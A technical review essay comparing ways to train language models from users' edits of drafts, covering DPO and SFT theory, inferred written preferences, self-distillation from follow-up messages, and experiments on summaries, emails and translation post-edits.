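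This parallel joins two lines of work that developed separately, and the published links between them tend to apply ideas from language models to robots. Cai and colleagues describe their predictive method as a bridge between preference-based learning and imitation, and as evidence that techniques like DPO can work for control. The claim that edits teach a value function needs the opposite argument, that what holds for takeovers also holds for edits to text.

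Text has two advantages in that argument. The first is that the rejected action is available in full. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes improvements made after the fact from interventions made while an agent is acting. The uncorrected behaviour is fully available for an improvement but has to be estimated for an intervention, which is why PVP could not use −1 as an ordinary reward. A draft doesn't have this problem, because the model finished the Tuesday sentence before the user changed it. The draft and the edited version both start from the same prompt and run to an end, as they must for V to cancel.

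The other advantage is that tokens are discrete. Rafailov and colleagues note that their interpretation doesn't generally hold in continuous spaces, such as the range of possible steering angles. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), methods like DPO can work outside text, such as in robotics, where each action has a fixed result. But continuous movements are a problem even then.

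The mathematics behind the value view fits text better than it fits the robots that inspired the comparison. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) takes a preference pair from each intervention without extra effort, but compares the actions by the distance between movements instead of by log-probability. As a robot's policy becomes more certain, its probabilities concentrate around one movement, so a small physical difference between two actions becomes a huge difference in log-probability and makes updates unstable. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related mismatch for robots that choose movements as tokens, because a token's probability doesn't reflect how large the physical error would be.

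Some robot methods compare whole stretches of behaviour, as an edit does. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) pairs a sequence of actions the robot predicted with the equally long sequence the human carried out instead. The method trains the robot to have a lower imitation loss on the human's sequence than on its own.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, goes further and learns a value function from such comparisons, using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's planned paths. The corrected path has to score higher on average than the planned one, but it need not be the best path. Wang draws a second set of comparisons from the moments before the person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting worse. The comparisons between paths were especially good for inferring the person's goal, while those from before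 the intervention were good for predicting when people would correct the robot.

A correction pair supplies the first kind of comparison but not the second, because the user sees a finished draft and the log doesn't show when they first noticed a problem. Wang's tests are also indirect. They measure only whether the learned value function is useful for those two tasks, because nobody can observe a person's true value function.

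Among methods for language models, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) comes closest to the robot setting. It trains agents that use tools and interfaces by comparing an expert's action with a wrong action that the current model is likely to take in the same state. It skips a step if the model proposes nothing that differs in substance from the expert's action, so differences in formatting don't count as mistakes. A developer could apply the same idea to an edit with several changes by comparing "4" with "3" after "Thursday at", rather than comparing "4" after "Thursday at" with "3" after "Tuesday at". But the user never saw a draft that said "Thursday at 3", so the developer would be guessing that the user would still have changed the time.

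### Reward or advantage?

The mapping between rewards and Q-functions is older than DPO. By Rafailov and colleagues' account, Garg and colleagues first used it for imitation in 2022, in a method called inverse soft Q-learning. The method learns a Q-function and recovers the reward from it, instead of learning a reward and then a policy that maximises it. Hejna and Sadigh then applied the mapping to human preferences. Unlike the derivation for text, both methods needed a discount factor below 1 and an additional loop of reinforcement learning.

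A separate line of research concerns what preferences reveal. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people prefer the option with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible decisions, whereas the usual assumption is that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Their example has two short paths that each lose two points, so the total rewards are equal. One path is optimal, but the other leaves the traveller four points worse off than the best choices would have. Most people would probably prefer the optimal one. Knox and colleagues had earlier found that regret predicts actual human preferences better than total reward does.

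If that is right, a function fitted to human preferences approximates the optimal advantage, even when its designers call it a reward. Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna and colleagues, builds on this by assuming that preferences follow advantages, which allows training like DPO's in tasks other than text. Peng and colleagues mention a similar idea from robotics, an older method called COACH that treats a person's labels as signs of advantage instead of reward.

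The two accounts agree for a completed email. The regret of a text is V(s₀) minus its total reward minus the value of the state in which it ends. Both texts share V(s₀), and the end state of a finished text has zero value, so comparing regrets is the same as comparing rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that the two accounts coincide exactly when the texts have the same start and a true end, and each action has a fixed result.

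The accounts can differ when the edited text is one reply in a longer conversation. A user might cut a paragraph from a chatbot's reply because it would take the discussion off course, in which case the value of the rest of the conversation matters. Knox and colleagues treat a whole reply as one action when they discuss language models, and they take no position on whether to treat individual tokens as decisions. If people do judge by regret, the implicit reward can still serve as an advantage, but the reason is no longer that the text has ended.

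### What later work adds and disputes

Researchers have mostly used the derivation to justify treating tokens differently. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4 score each sentence of an answer on qualities such as correctness and clarity, then multiply the sentence's log-ratios by its score, which amounts to giving each sentence its own β. On Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges answers, a version of Qwen2-7B scored 30.3% with this method and 29.4% with ordinary DPO. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the difference could be noise. Edits show which sentences the user changed, so they might provide such weights without a scoring model, but these experiments didn't use edits.

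*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) adds a discount factor to the derivation, so that tokens near the start of an answer count more. Its rationale is that a model becomes less uncertain as it has more text to go on. Applied to edits, the discount would give more weight to a wrong weekday in the first sentence than to the same mistake in the last, though a user who corrects both probably wouldn't consider the first more serious.

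*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the Q-function interpretation to transfer preferences from a DPO-trained model to another model. *Se-DPO* (2026) also starts from the token-level interpretation, but finds that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change considerably during training, so a partly trained model may be an unreliable guide to a user's priorities.

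The most basic challenge is that the mathematics may be correct without achieving much. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) explains that a policy can be converted into its Q-function just by taking a logarithm, while converting a reward into a Q-function requires solving a hard reinforcement learning problem. DPO avoids that problem by learning the Q-function directly, but this is statistically as hard as learning the policy.

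The meeting example shows why a reward might be easier to learn than a Q-function. "The day must match the one in the message" is a short rule, and a reward model that learned it could score any finished sentence. A Q-function has to reflect the same rule at every point in every unfinished sentence, and also account for how well the sentence could still turn out. A few hundred corrections might be enough to teach the rule but not the Q-function. So a developer who trains on edits with DPO gets a value function, but not necessarily with fewer edits than it would take to teach the model the right words directly.

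## Two rival views: copy the edited text, or infer the reason for the edit

The imitation view is that the model should learn the right words directly, through SFT on the edited text. There is a good case for this. The user read the edited text and was willing to send it. SFT also has fewer parts that can go wrong. It doesn't need a value function, reference model or β, and unlike DPO, it learns from empty edits.

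Misra and colleagues state the case mathematically by treating the model and the user who edits its drafts as a single writer. SFT on the edited texts trains the model to copy this combined writer. If the user has at least a probability γ of turning any given draft into the best possible text, and if the paper's assumption about how users behave in aggregate holds, the combined writer's distance from the ideal policy is at most 1 − γ times the model's own distance. With γ at 0.3, copying the edits perfectly would remove at least 30% of the gap, and another round of drafting and editing would remove at least 30% of what remained.

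This is less useful when the user knows something the model can't see. In the private-day version of the meeting example, SFT would only teach the model to guess each weekday as often as it appears in the edited emails.

SFT also discards the information that the draft was worse. Suppose the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6, "Thursday" 0.3 and the abbreviation "Thurs" 0.1, and the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday". The table shows how strongly each loss raises or lowers each word's logit, omitting a factor shared by every word in a column.

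| Next word | Push from SFT | Push from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | +0.7 | +1 |
| Tuesday | −0.6 | −1 |
| Thurs | −0.1 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still lowers the probability of "Tuesday", but only because the model had given that word a high probability. It would do the same if the user had never seen the word, and it also lowers the probability of "Thurs", which nobody objected to.

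### Turning an edit into a written preference

The inference view starts from a different worry, that little of an edited text will be useful again. A user might turn a summary of a town's history into bullet points. The next article will be about something else, but the user's preference for bullet points will still apply. A model trained on thousands of pairs of original and edited texts might learn that preference by itself, but one user may make only a few dozen edits.

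Gao and colleagues add practical reasons not to train at all. Fine-tuning a separate model for each user is expensive and can undo the safety guarantees that came from testing the original model. A written preference leaves the model unchanged, and the user can read and correct it.

Their framework, PRELUDE, runs in rounds. In each round the system guesses the user's preference from earlier edits, writes a draft to suit it, and incurs a cost equal to the edit distance. The aim is to keep the total cost low. CIPHER, their method for making the guess, works like this:

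1. Turn the new prompt into a vector and find the k earlier prompts with the most similar vectors.
2. Fetch the preferences stored with those prompts and, if there are several, have the language model merge them into one description.
3. Put the description in the prompt and generate the draft.
4. After the user has edited the draft, measure the edit distance. If it exceeds a threshold, ask the language model which preference best explains the edit. Otherwise, keep the description from step 3.
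5. Store the result with the new prompt.

Step 4 uses empty edits differently from SFT. When the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description that led to the successful draft, because a model asked to explain the edit would answer that the user has no preference.

### What the simulated user's edits cost

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising articles and writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. The articles came from five kinds of source and the notes from four, and each kind had its own hidden preference. For encyclopedia articles, the preference was for brief, parallel bullet points, and for news articles it was for a playful story for young children. The system's input did not include the kind of source.

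GPT-4 played both the user and the assistant. The researchers first asked it whether a draft matched the hidden preference, and asked for a revision only if the answer was no. When they skipped the first question, GPT-4 revised every draft, even those that already matched it. The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
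| One preference, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred again each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits as examples in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same examples, with a preference inferred on the spot | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, with five similar prompts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

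CIPHER reduced the amount of user editing by nearly a third for summaries and by two-thirds for emails. It also used far fewer tokens than the method that put past edits in the prompt. Both methods that applied one preference to everything did worse on summaries than no learning, so inferring the wrong reason for an edit can be worse than inferring none. None of the baselines fine-tuned a model, so these results don't show whether CIPHER beats SFT.

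CIPHER's outputs still needed about five times as much editing as those of a system given the true preference. For summaries, its description of the user's preference was closer to the right hidden preference than to any other in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% by chance. It failed most often at explaining the edit. For example, the model often missed that the user wanted something short.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated user edited by following a written description, so there was always a description to find. The inference view depends on this also being true of real people's edits, which the experiment didn't test. A small check with people didn't test it either, because Gao and colleagues told the three participants which preference to apply. The participants edited a mixture of outputs, with a total edit distance of 211 for those from CIPHER and 98 for those from the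 system with the true preference.

Factual corrections are harder to explain this way. A good explanation of the Tuesday edit would be "take the day from the message" if a message stated it, and perhaps "leave the day blank" if none did. A poor one would be "prefers meetings on Thursdays". The original and edited texts are consistent with all three explanations, and PRELUDE doesn't test whether a model can choose between them, because its hidden preferences all concern style and form.

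### Later tests of written preferences

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticise the benchmark on other grounds. Four of the five hidden preferences for summaries ask for something short, brief or concise, and some match what the model does anyway. The two-stage user also leaves both good and excellent drafts unedited, so its edits can't show which is better. In their own benchmark, PLUME, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, so the model's draft can't influence the text. This tests inference more fairly but no longer tests learning from edits.

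PROSE writes a text using its current description of the user's preferences, compares the result with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then drops any part of the description that the user's earlier texts don't support. On a scale where 0% means using no preference and 100% means using the true one, CIPHER scored 40% and PROSE 73%, averaged over four language models. A one-step version of PROSE that works like CIPHER scored 61%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from better-worded prompts.

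Placing the user's past texts in the prompt, with no description, scored 84%. Descriptions scored slightly higher with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. They were better for tone, such as "be sharply critical", while examples were better for overall form, such as the style of a tweet. Using both scored 88%. Writing the reason down therefore seems to lose something that the texts contain, at least for weaker models. But a model that reads examples may also be inferring a reason without stating it, so the result doesn't clearly favor imitation.

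All of these scores come from simulated users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked both GPT-4o and 30 people to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience such as children watching television. When GPT-4o was the editor, both written preferences and past examples brought the drafts closer to the edited texts after one round, but later rounds brought no further improvement.

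With human participants, past examples brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. Written preferences did, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust that result, because all eight people in that group seemed to do little more than cut sentences, and the slower software may have driven away the more careful participants.

People's edits were also harder to explain. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, against 157 for GPT-4o's. In one case the system correctly inferred that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it recorded no target length, and later summaries didn't get shorter. These results are a good reason to doubt that gains with a simulated user will carry over to real ones. They don't refute CIPHER, because Gröner and Chiou used simplified methods without its retrieval step and excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished.

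### Learning from the user's next message

A system can also use a reason without writing it down. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on conversations instead of edits. Each training example consists of a prompt, the model's reply and the user's next message, which often explains what was wrong with the reply. In one exchange from the paper, the user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains.

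The method doesn't generate a new reply. It shows the same model the prompt again, this time with the user's message added as guidance, and goes through the old reply to find how likely each token is now. The training signal for token i is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where y_<i is the reply up to that token. Training raises the probability of tokens for which A_i is positive and lowers the rest. This is self-distillation, in which the model that has seen the follow-up acts as a teacher for the same model without it. The method's name is self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO, but it has no connection to DPO.

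Suppose the model has written "Tuesday" and the user replies, "It's Thursday, check the message." With invented probabilities, the signals are:

| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.6 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| Thursday | 0.3 | 0.95 | +1.2 |
| Any other word | 0.1 | 0.02 | −1.6 |

The reply contains "Tuesday" but not "Thursday", so this update uses only the −3.0. Lowering the probability of "Tuesday" raises the probability of "Thursday". Words that don't depend on the day get signals near zero.

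Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 such examples from 14,000 real conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they showed signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models learned from text that wasn't their own, which the theory doesn't strictly allow. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval uses another model to compare answers, IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions, and these Arena-Hard prompts cover mathematics and coding.

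| Model | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | Selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the scores are reported without error margins. The only model with a large gain got worse at mathematics and coding.

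For comparison, they also ran SFT on the logged replies, which lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. This isn't a fair test of the imitation view, because no user had corrected the replies. Older models had written some of them, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. But the result suggests a risk in treating every uncorrected draft as an edit with no changes and training a model to copy it.

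The method looked stronger at adapting to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 exchanges, it won over 95%. These results matched or exceeded those from writing the preference in the original model's prompt. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. However, the same language model played the user and judged the answers, so Gröner and Chiou's doubts also apply here.

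The signals were close to zero when the follow-up changed the subject, such as when a user requested an email and then asked for a sum. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no such protection against a user who pushes the model toward misleading or unsafe answers.

Other projects have used similar methods. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a model that has read a critique as the teacher, and *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains shopping assistants on what customers tell them. The follow-up isn't always informative enough. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent searches for a customer using invented details and learns only that nobody was found. A short summary of what happened later moved the training signal to the point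 where the agent went wrong. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from showing the teacher the feedback, and proposes also training the model to predict that feedback.

### Is the log-ratio an advantage?

Kleine Buening and colleagues call A_i a token-level advantage. It has the same form as DPO's implicit reward with β set to 1, except that the model that has seen the follow-up replaces the trained model, and the model that hasn't replaces the reference model. By the derivation of Rafailov and colleagues, A_i is exactly an advantage under some reward. That reward isn't necessarily the user's, since the model may have misunderstood the message.

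To connect the two, Kleine Buening and colleagues make assumptions that they call idealised. The user is more likely to send a message the more reward it brings, and the language model takes account of the message as Bayes' rule would. For a whole reply, the log-ratio averaged over possible follow-ups is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's hidden reward. Z is the average of e raised to the reward, taken over the messages the user might have sent before seeing the reply. They interpret training as maximising r, apart from the second term.

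That term matters, though, because Z depends on the reply and so doesn't cancel, unlike V(s₀) in DPO's derivation. Suppose two follow-ups are equally likely before the user sees the reply. A reply with a reward of 5 after either one has an average log-ratio of zero. A reply with a reward of 2 after one and 0 after the other has an average log-ratio of 0.33, although its average reward is only 1.76. So even under these assumptions, a better reply can score lower, because the log-ratio measures how much the reply changes what the user is likely to write next.

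The log-ratio is also unbounded, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out for this kind of training in general. If the follow-up reduced the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.6 to one in a million, the signal would be −13.3 instead of −3.0. One confident misreading could therefore outweigh several correct but milder signals. PVP prevents this by using labels of +1 and −1.

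Self-distillation combines the inference and value views. It gives each token its own number, as a value function would, but bases that number on what the model infers the user meant, whereas DPO derives it from comparing two texts. If a user changed "Hey" to "Dear" and left "Cheers" at the end, DPO would not directly train the model to prefer a different ending. A model that inferred a wish for formality could also lower the number for "Cheers", which would be an improvement only if the inference was right.

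Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test their method with edited drafts. A developer could show the model the edited text in place of the follow-up message, but a model that can see the finished answer may copy it. Every word in the draft that differed from the edit would then get a large negative signal, even if the difference was harmless, and the method would amount to imitation.

### Five points of dispute

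1. On the imitation view the edited text is the goal, on the value view it only has to be better than the draft, and on the inference view it is one example of what the user's reason would produce.
2. The value view implies that training can give the credit to the corrected words, whereas SFT weights every word equally and an inferred reason may apply to words that the user never touched.
3. When the draft and the edit are almost identical, the value view has its cleanest comparison, but DPO's loss can fall while both texts become less likely, which SFT's loss does not allow.
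4. For text that nobody corrected, SFT copies the draft, a value function would need some way to spread value to it, and a stored preference applies to any similar prompt.
5. The imitation and value views both depend on the edited text being better, while the inference view leaves room to explain an edit by private knowledge, habit or a mistake.

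## Is the edited text the goal or only better than the draft?

Suppose the draft of the meeting email also contained a clumsy second sentence. A user in a hurry might change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and leave the clumsy sentence alone. The edited email is better than the draft, but it isn't the best email the user could have written. SFT trains the model to copy the whole edited email, including the clumsy sentence, whereas DPO requires only that the edited email be ranked above the draft.

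*Coactive Learning*, by Shivaswamy and Joachims, describes a user who corrects a system's output, such as a ranking of search results, by returning something slightly better but not necessarily the best possible. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They argue that an edited text is typically not good enough to use as the target in supervised training, so they require only that it improve on the draft.

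Misra and colleagues compare the two assumptions most directly. They determine when each should work better, then train models on edits from users who fix all of a draft's problems and users who fix only some.

### Three signals in one edit log

A log of edits provides a target for SFT, a preference for DPO, and an edit distance, which measures how much the editor changed the draft. A developer can train a model to predict the edit distance for a new draft, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write text with a low predicted distance.

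The cost model would learn from the Tuesday correction that the draft needed one change, but not which word was wrong or what should have replaced it. But unlike DPO, it can learn from empty edits.

A cost model can also be badly wrong about text unlike any draft in the log, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit such errors. Misra and colleagues therefore consider, in their analysis, every cost function that fits the log reasonably well and use the highest cost any of them predicts. This is impractical to compute in general, and they did not run the cost method in their experiments.

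### What the balance assumption requires

Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the user turns draft y into y′, and let c(x, y) be the edit distance that a draft y can be expected to incur. The ideal policy keeps this cost low without moving too far from the reference model:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( −c(x, y) / β )

The assumption about how users behave in aggregate, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation, is then

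q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π_opt(y′ | x) / π_opt(y | x)

To get from here to Bradley-Terry preferences, consider how a log comes to contain a particular pair of texts. Either the model drafted y and the user changed it to y′, or the model drafted y′ and the user changed it to y. The probability that y′ is the edited text is therefore

P = π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) / [ π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) + π_ref(y′ | x) q(y | x, y′) ]

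The balance equation lets us replace the two q terms with π_opt(y′ | x) and π_opt(y | x). After we insert the formula for π_opt, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

P = σ( ( c(x, y) − c(x, y′) ) / β )

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with lower cost in place of higher reward. It justifies using DPO on edits even though the user wrote one of the two texts.

Suppose that only the Tuesday and Thursday sentences are possible and that the reference model writes the Tuesday sentence two-thirds of the time. The user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" with probability 0.8 and wrongly changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" with probability 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 8, so the ideal policy must write "Thursday" eight times in nine. The expected costs of the two sentences are 0.8 and 0.1, and the formula for π_opt gives the required odds only if β is about 0.25. In the log, 94% of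 the changes are from "Tuesday" to "Thursday", and σ(0.7 / 0.25) is also about 0.94.

The user's behaviour fixed β in this example, but with thousands of possible texts, a single β would have to fit every pair at once, which is a demanding condition. The equation also cannot hold for a perfectly reliable user. If nobody ever changed "Thursday" to "Tuesday", the ratio would be infinite, and no ideal policy that gave "Tuesday" a nonzero probability could match it. Similarly, people often expand rough notes into a full email but rarely do the reverse.

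Misra and colleagues work through one case that satisfies the equation. In it, the user produces the best text with some extra probability and otherwise picks at random from all possible texts, so the edited text doesn't depend on the draft. Real edits usually stay close to the draft, so the assumption is better treated as a mathematical convenience than as a description of editing.

### When each method should win

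The balance equation also implies that if the ideal policy wrote the drafts, the user's edits would leave the overall distribution of texts unchanged. From any other starting point, editing brings the distribution closer to the ideal one. The contraction lemma, which gave SFT its guarantee earlier, shows that the distance after editing is at most 1 − γ times the distance before, where γ is the smallest probability, across all drafts, that the user's edit produces the best text. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities they assign to each text.

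In the two-sentence example, the reference model writes "Thursday" with probability 0.33 and the ideal policy with probability 0.89, so the distance between them is 0.56. After editing, 83% of the sentences contain "Thursday", and the distance to the ideal policy is 0.06. With γ at 0.8, the lemma guarantees a distance of at most 0.11. This guarantee doesn't cover individual edits, and this user still makes one correct draft in ten worse.

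The lemma is much weaker for long texts, because γ counts only the exact wording of the best text. A user might well turn any draft of a one-line message into the best version, but the chance of doing so for a page-long summary is close to zero. The lemma then guarantees almost no progress, even if the user improves every draft.

Misra and colleagues use these assumptions to derive a theorem for each signal, giving an amount of data that is enough to bring the model's excess cost below a chosen level. With SFT, part of the excess cost shrinks as the log grows, but another part depends on 1 − γ and on how far the drafts were from ideal. More data can't remove that second part, but an appendix shows that repeated rounds of drafting, editing and retraining can. Each round needs more edits than the last, about twice as many if γ is 0.3.

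DPO has no such leftover error. If the balance equation holds, enough pairs will bring the model as close to the ideal policy as the developer wants. The number of pairs needed depends on coverage, meaning how much larger the model's errors can be on text it would write after training than on text in the log. The number also grows as the slope of the logistic function falls. The formula divides by the square of that slope, which is never more than one quarter, so the slope raises the requirement at least sixteenfold. Misra and colleagues say that DPO can need much less data than SFT when coverage is good. Based on the formulas, any such advantage seems to come from avoiding SFT's leftover error rather than from learning faster.

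Only the result for learning from cost doesn't rely on the balance equation. This method should do well when the reference model already, at least occasionally, writes the kind of text the ideal policy would write, and when the cost follows a simple rule, for example if the amount of editing depends mainly on the length of the draft.

### Users who finish the job and users who don't

The experiment reused the two tasks of Gao and colleagues, summarising articles and writing emails, with a hidden user preference for each source of articles. This version used four sources, including books and legislation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts and then learned from the edits. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user.

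Misra and colleagues created two versions of this user. The strong user applies every preference in the description, and the weak user applies only a random few each time. If the description asks for a brief second-person narrative that shows emotion, a weak user might only shorten the draft. A text that satisfies all the preferences also satisfies any subset of them, so both users have the same ideal text. They differ only in how far one edit moves the draft toward that text.

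Each kind of user edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. After training, the models wrote 200 drafts per task, always for a strong user. The researchers repeated every experiment with three random seeds and also tested the trained models on a different simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B. The combined loss in the table is a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses.

Each cell gives the mean edit distance divided by the draft's length, first for the Qwen user and then for the Llama user. Lower is better, and deleting an entire draft adds 1, not counting any new text the user writes.

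| Method | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
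| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

The SFT results largely matched the theory. On summaries, SFT reduced editing by 43% when the training edits were thorough and by almost nothing when they were partial, although the figure for partial edits varied widely between seeds.

DPO did best relative to SFT on emails, where it scored 0.34 with either kind of training data. This is the clearest support for the idea that an edited text need only be better than the draft, since training on partial edits worked as well as training on complete ones. On summaries with weak-user data, DPO also beat SFT for the Qwen user, but the two methods were level for the Llama user.

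The strangest result is the 1.08 for DPO trained on the strong user's summaries, which is worse than no training and worse than DPO trained on the weak user's summaries. Nothing in the theory explains why more thorough edits should hurt, so something probably went wrong in training.

Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers therefore cut off every method's outputs once they began repeating a stretch of 200 characters, so the DPO scores are for trimmed outputs. A developer could trim outputs too, but the need to do so suggests that the training was unstable.

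The researchers' choice of training settings may also have hurt DPO. They picked the settings that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edited texts. SFT trains the model to maximise the probability of edited texts, but DPO doesn't, so they could easily have missed DPO's best version.

The combined loss did far better on summaries than either loss alone, perhaps because the SFT term keeps the edited text from becoming unlikely. For emails with weak-user data, though, it did no better than the untrained model for the Qwen user, so adding SFT removed DPO's gain. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose the weight on the SFT term badly there.

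In sample outputs, the model trained with the combined loss still sometimes used the wrong style. It wrote a summary as questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and wrote plain prose for one who wanted questions and answers. It seems to have learned the styles without always recognising which one an article called for.

### Choosing a model after deployment

Because no method won everywhere, Misra and colleagues also let the test user's edits decide which model to use. Their selection rule, a bandit algorithm, tries the SFT, DPO and combined models once each. In every later round t it picks the model with the lowest value of

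average cost so far − α √( log t / N )

where N is the number of times it has used that model. The subtracted term is larger for models it has rarely used, so it keeps trying them occasionally. This needs no further training and very little data, which suits a single user.

The table shows that the selection rule usually came close to the best single model without requiring advance knowledge of which one that was. Its largest shortfall across the four settings averaged 0.159 with the Qwen user, compared with 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. But the combined loss had a largest shortfall of 0.161, so the selection rule's advantage over it is too small to be meaningful.

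Chance must have affected at least one of the results. For emails with strong-user data and the Qwen user, the selection rule scored 0.420, slightly worse than the 0.416 of the worst of the three models it was choosing between. On average, a rule can't do worse than the worst model it can choose. The uncertainty may also be larger than the reported spread between seeds, because the account of computing time suggests that the seeds varied only the test rounds and not the training.

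The main pattern held when Llama replaced Qwen as the test user, which suggests that the models hadn't just learned Qwen's habits. But Llama worked from the same kind of written description, so the earlier doubts about simulated users still apply. Edit distance is also only a rough measure of user satisfaction.

### Edits by human translators

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with human users, and Misra and colleagues name a human study as future work. The nearest evidence comes from machine translation, where professionals routinely correct, or "post-edit", a system's output before publication.

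Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a language model on 7,000 corrected translations into German, from Wikipedia, and 9,290 into Russian, from Microsoft's software documentation and similar material. A different system had written the drafts. In place of DPO they used identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss is

L_IPO = ( log [ π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ] − log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1 / (2β) )²

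Their reason was that a post-edit always ranks above its draft, and DPO's loss keeps falling as training raises the log-odds of the edit over the draft. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed increase, much as PVP's squared loss toward fixed labels kept values bounded. With β at 0.1, that increase is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150.

The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations, with higher scores being better.

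| Text or training method | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Human edits | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Model without training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT and IPO losses together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT first, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT first, then both losses | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT brought the model level with the human edits, and preference training after SFT took it slightly past them, so the edits didn't limit the model's score on this metric. The gains over SFT alone were statistically significant, but people didn't judge the translations, and the researchers had used a smaller version of the same metric to decide when to stop training. SFT followed by preference training also scored better on MetricX, a separate metric.

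IPO alone failed on Russian because the untrained model couldn't do the task and often translated its instructions instead of the source text. As Berger and colleagues explain, a preference loss changes the ranking of two texts, and if both start out unlikely, both can stay unlikely. Running SFT first makes the edited text something the model might write. SFT could also use the 57% of Russian drafts that the translators had left unchanged.

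The model can also write the better text itself. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people comment on parts of an answer and the current model revises it, in the hope that fine-tuning can then teach the model to produce the revised text. This avoids asking the model to imitate a human writer, but it loses the main advantage of users' edits, which is that people make them anyway.

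Outside translation, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) reports that DPO beat likelihood training on the edited summaries alone. DPO also used the rejected drafts, which gave it an advantage. The experiment used GPT-2, a small and much older model.

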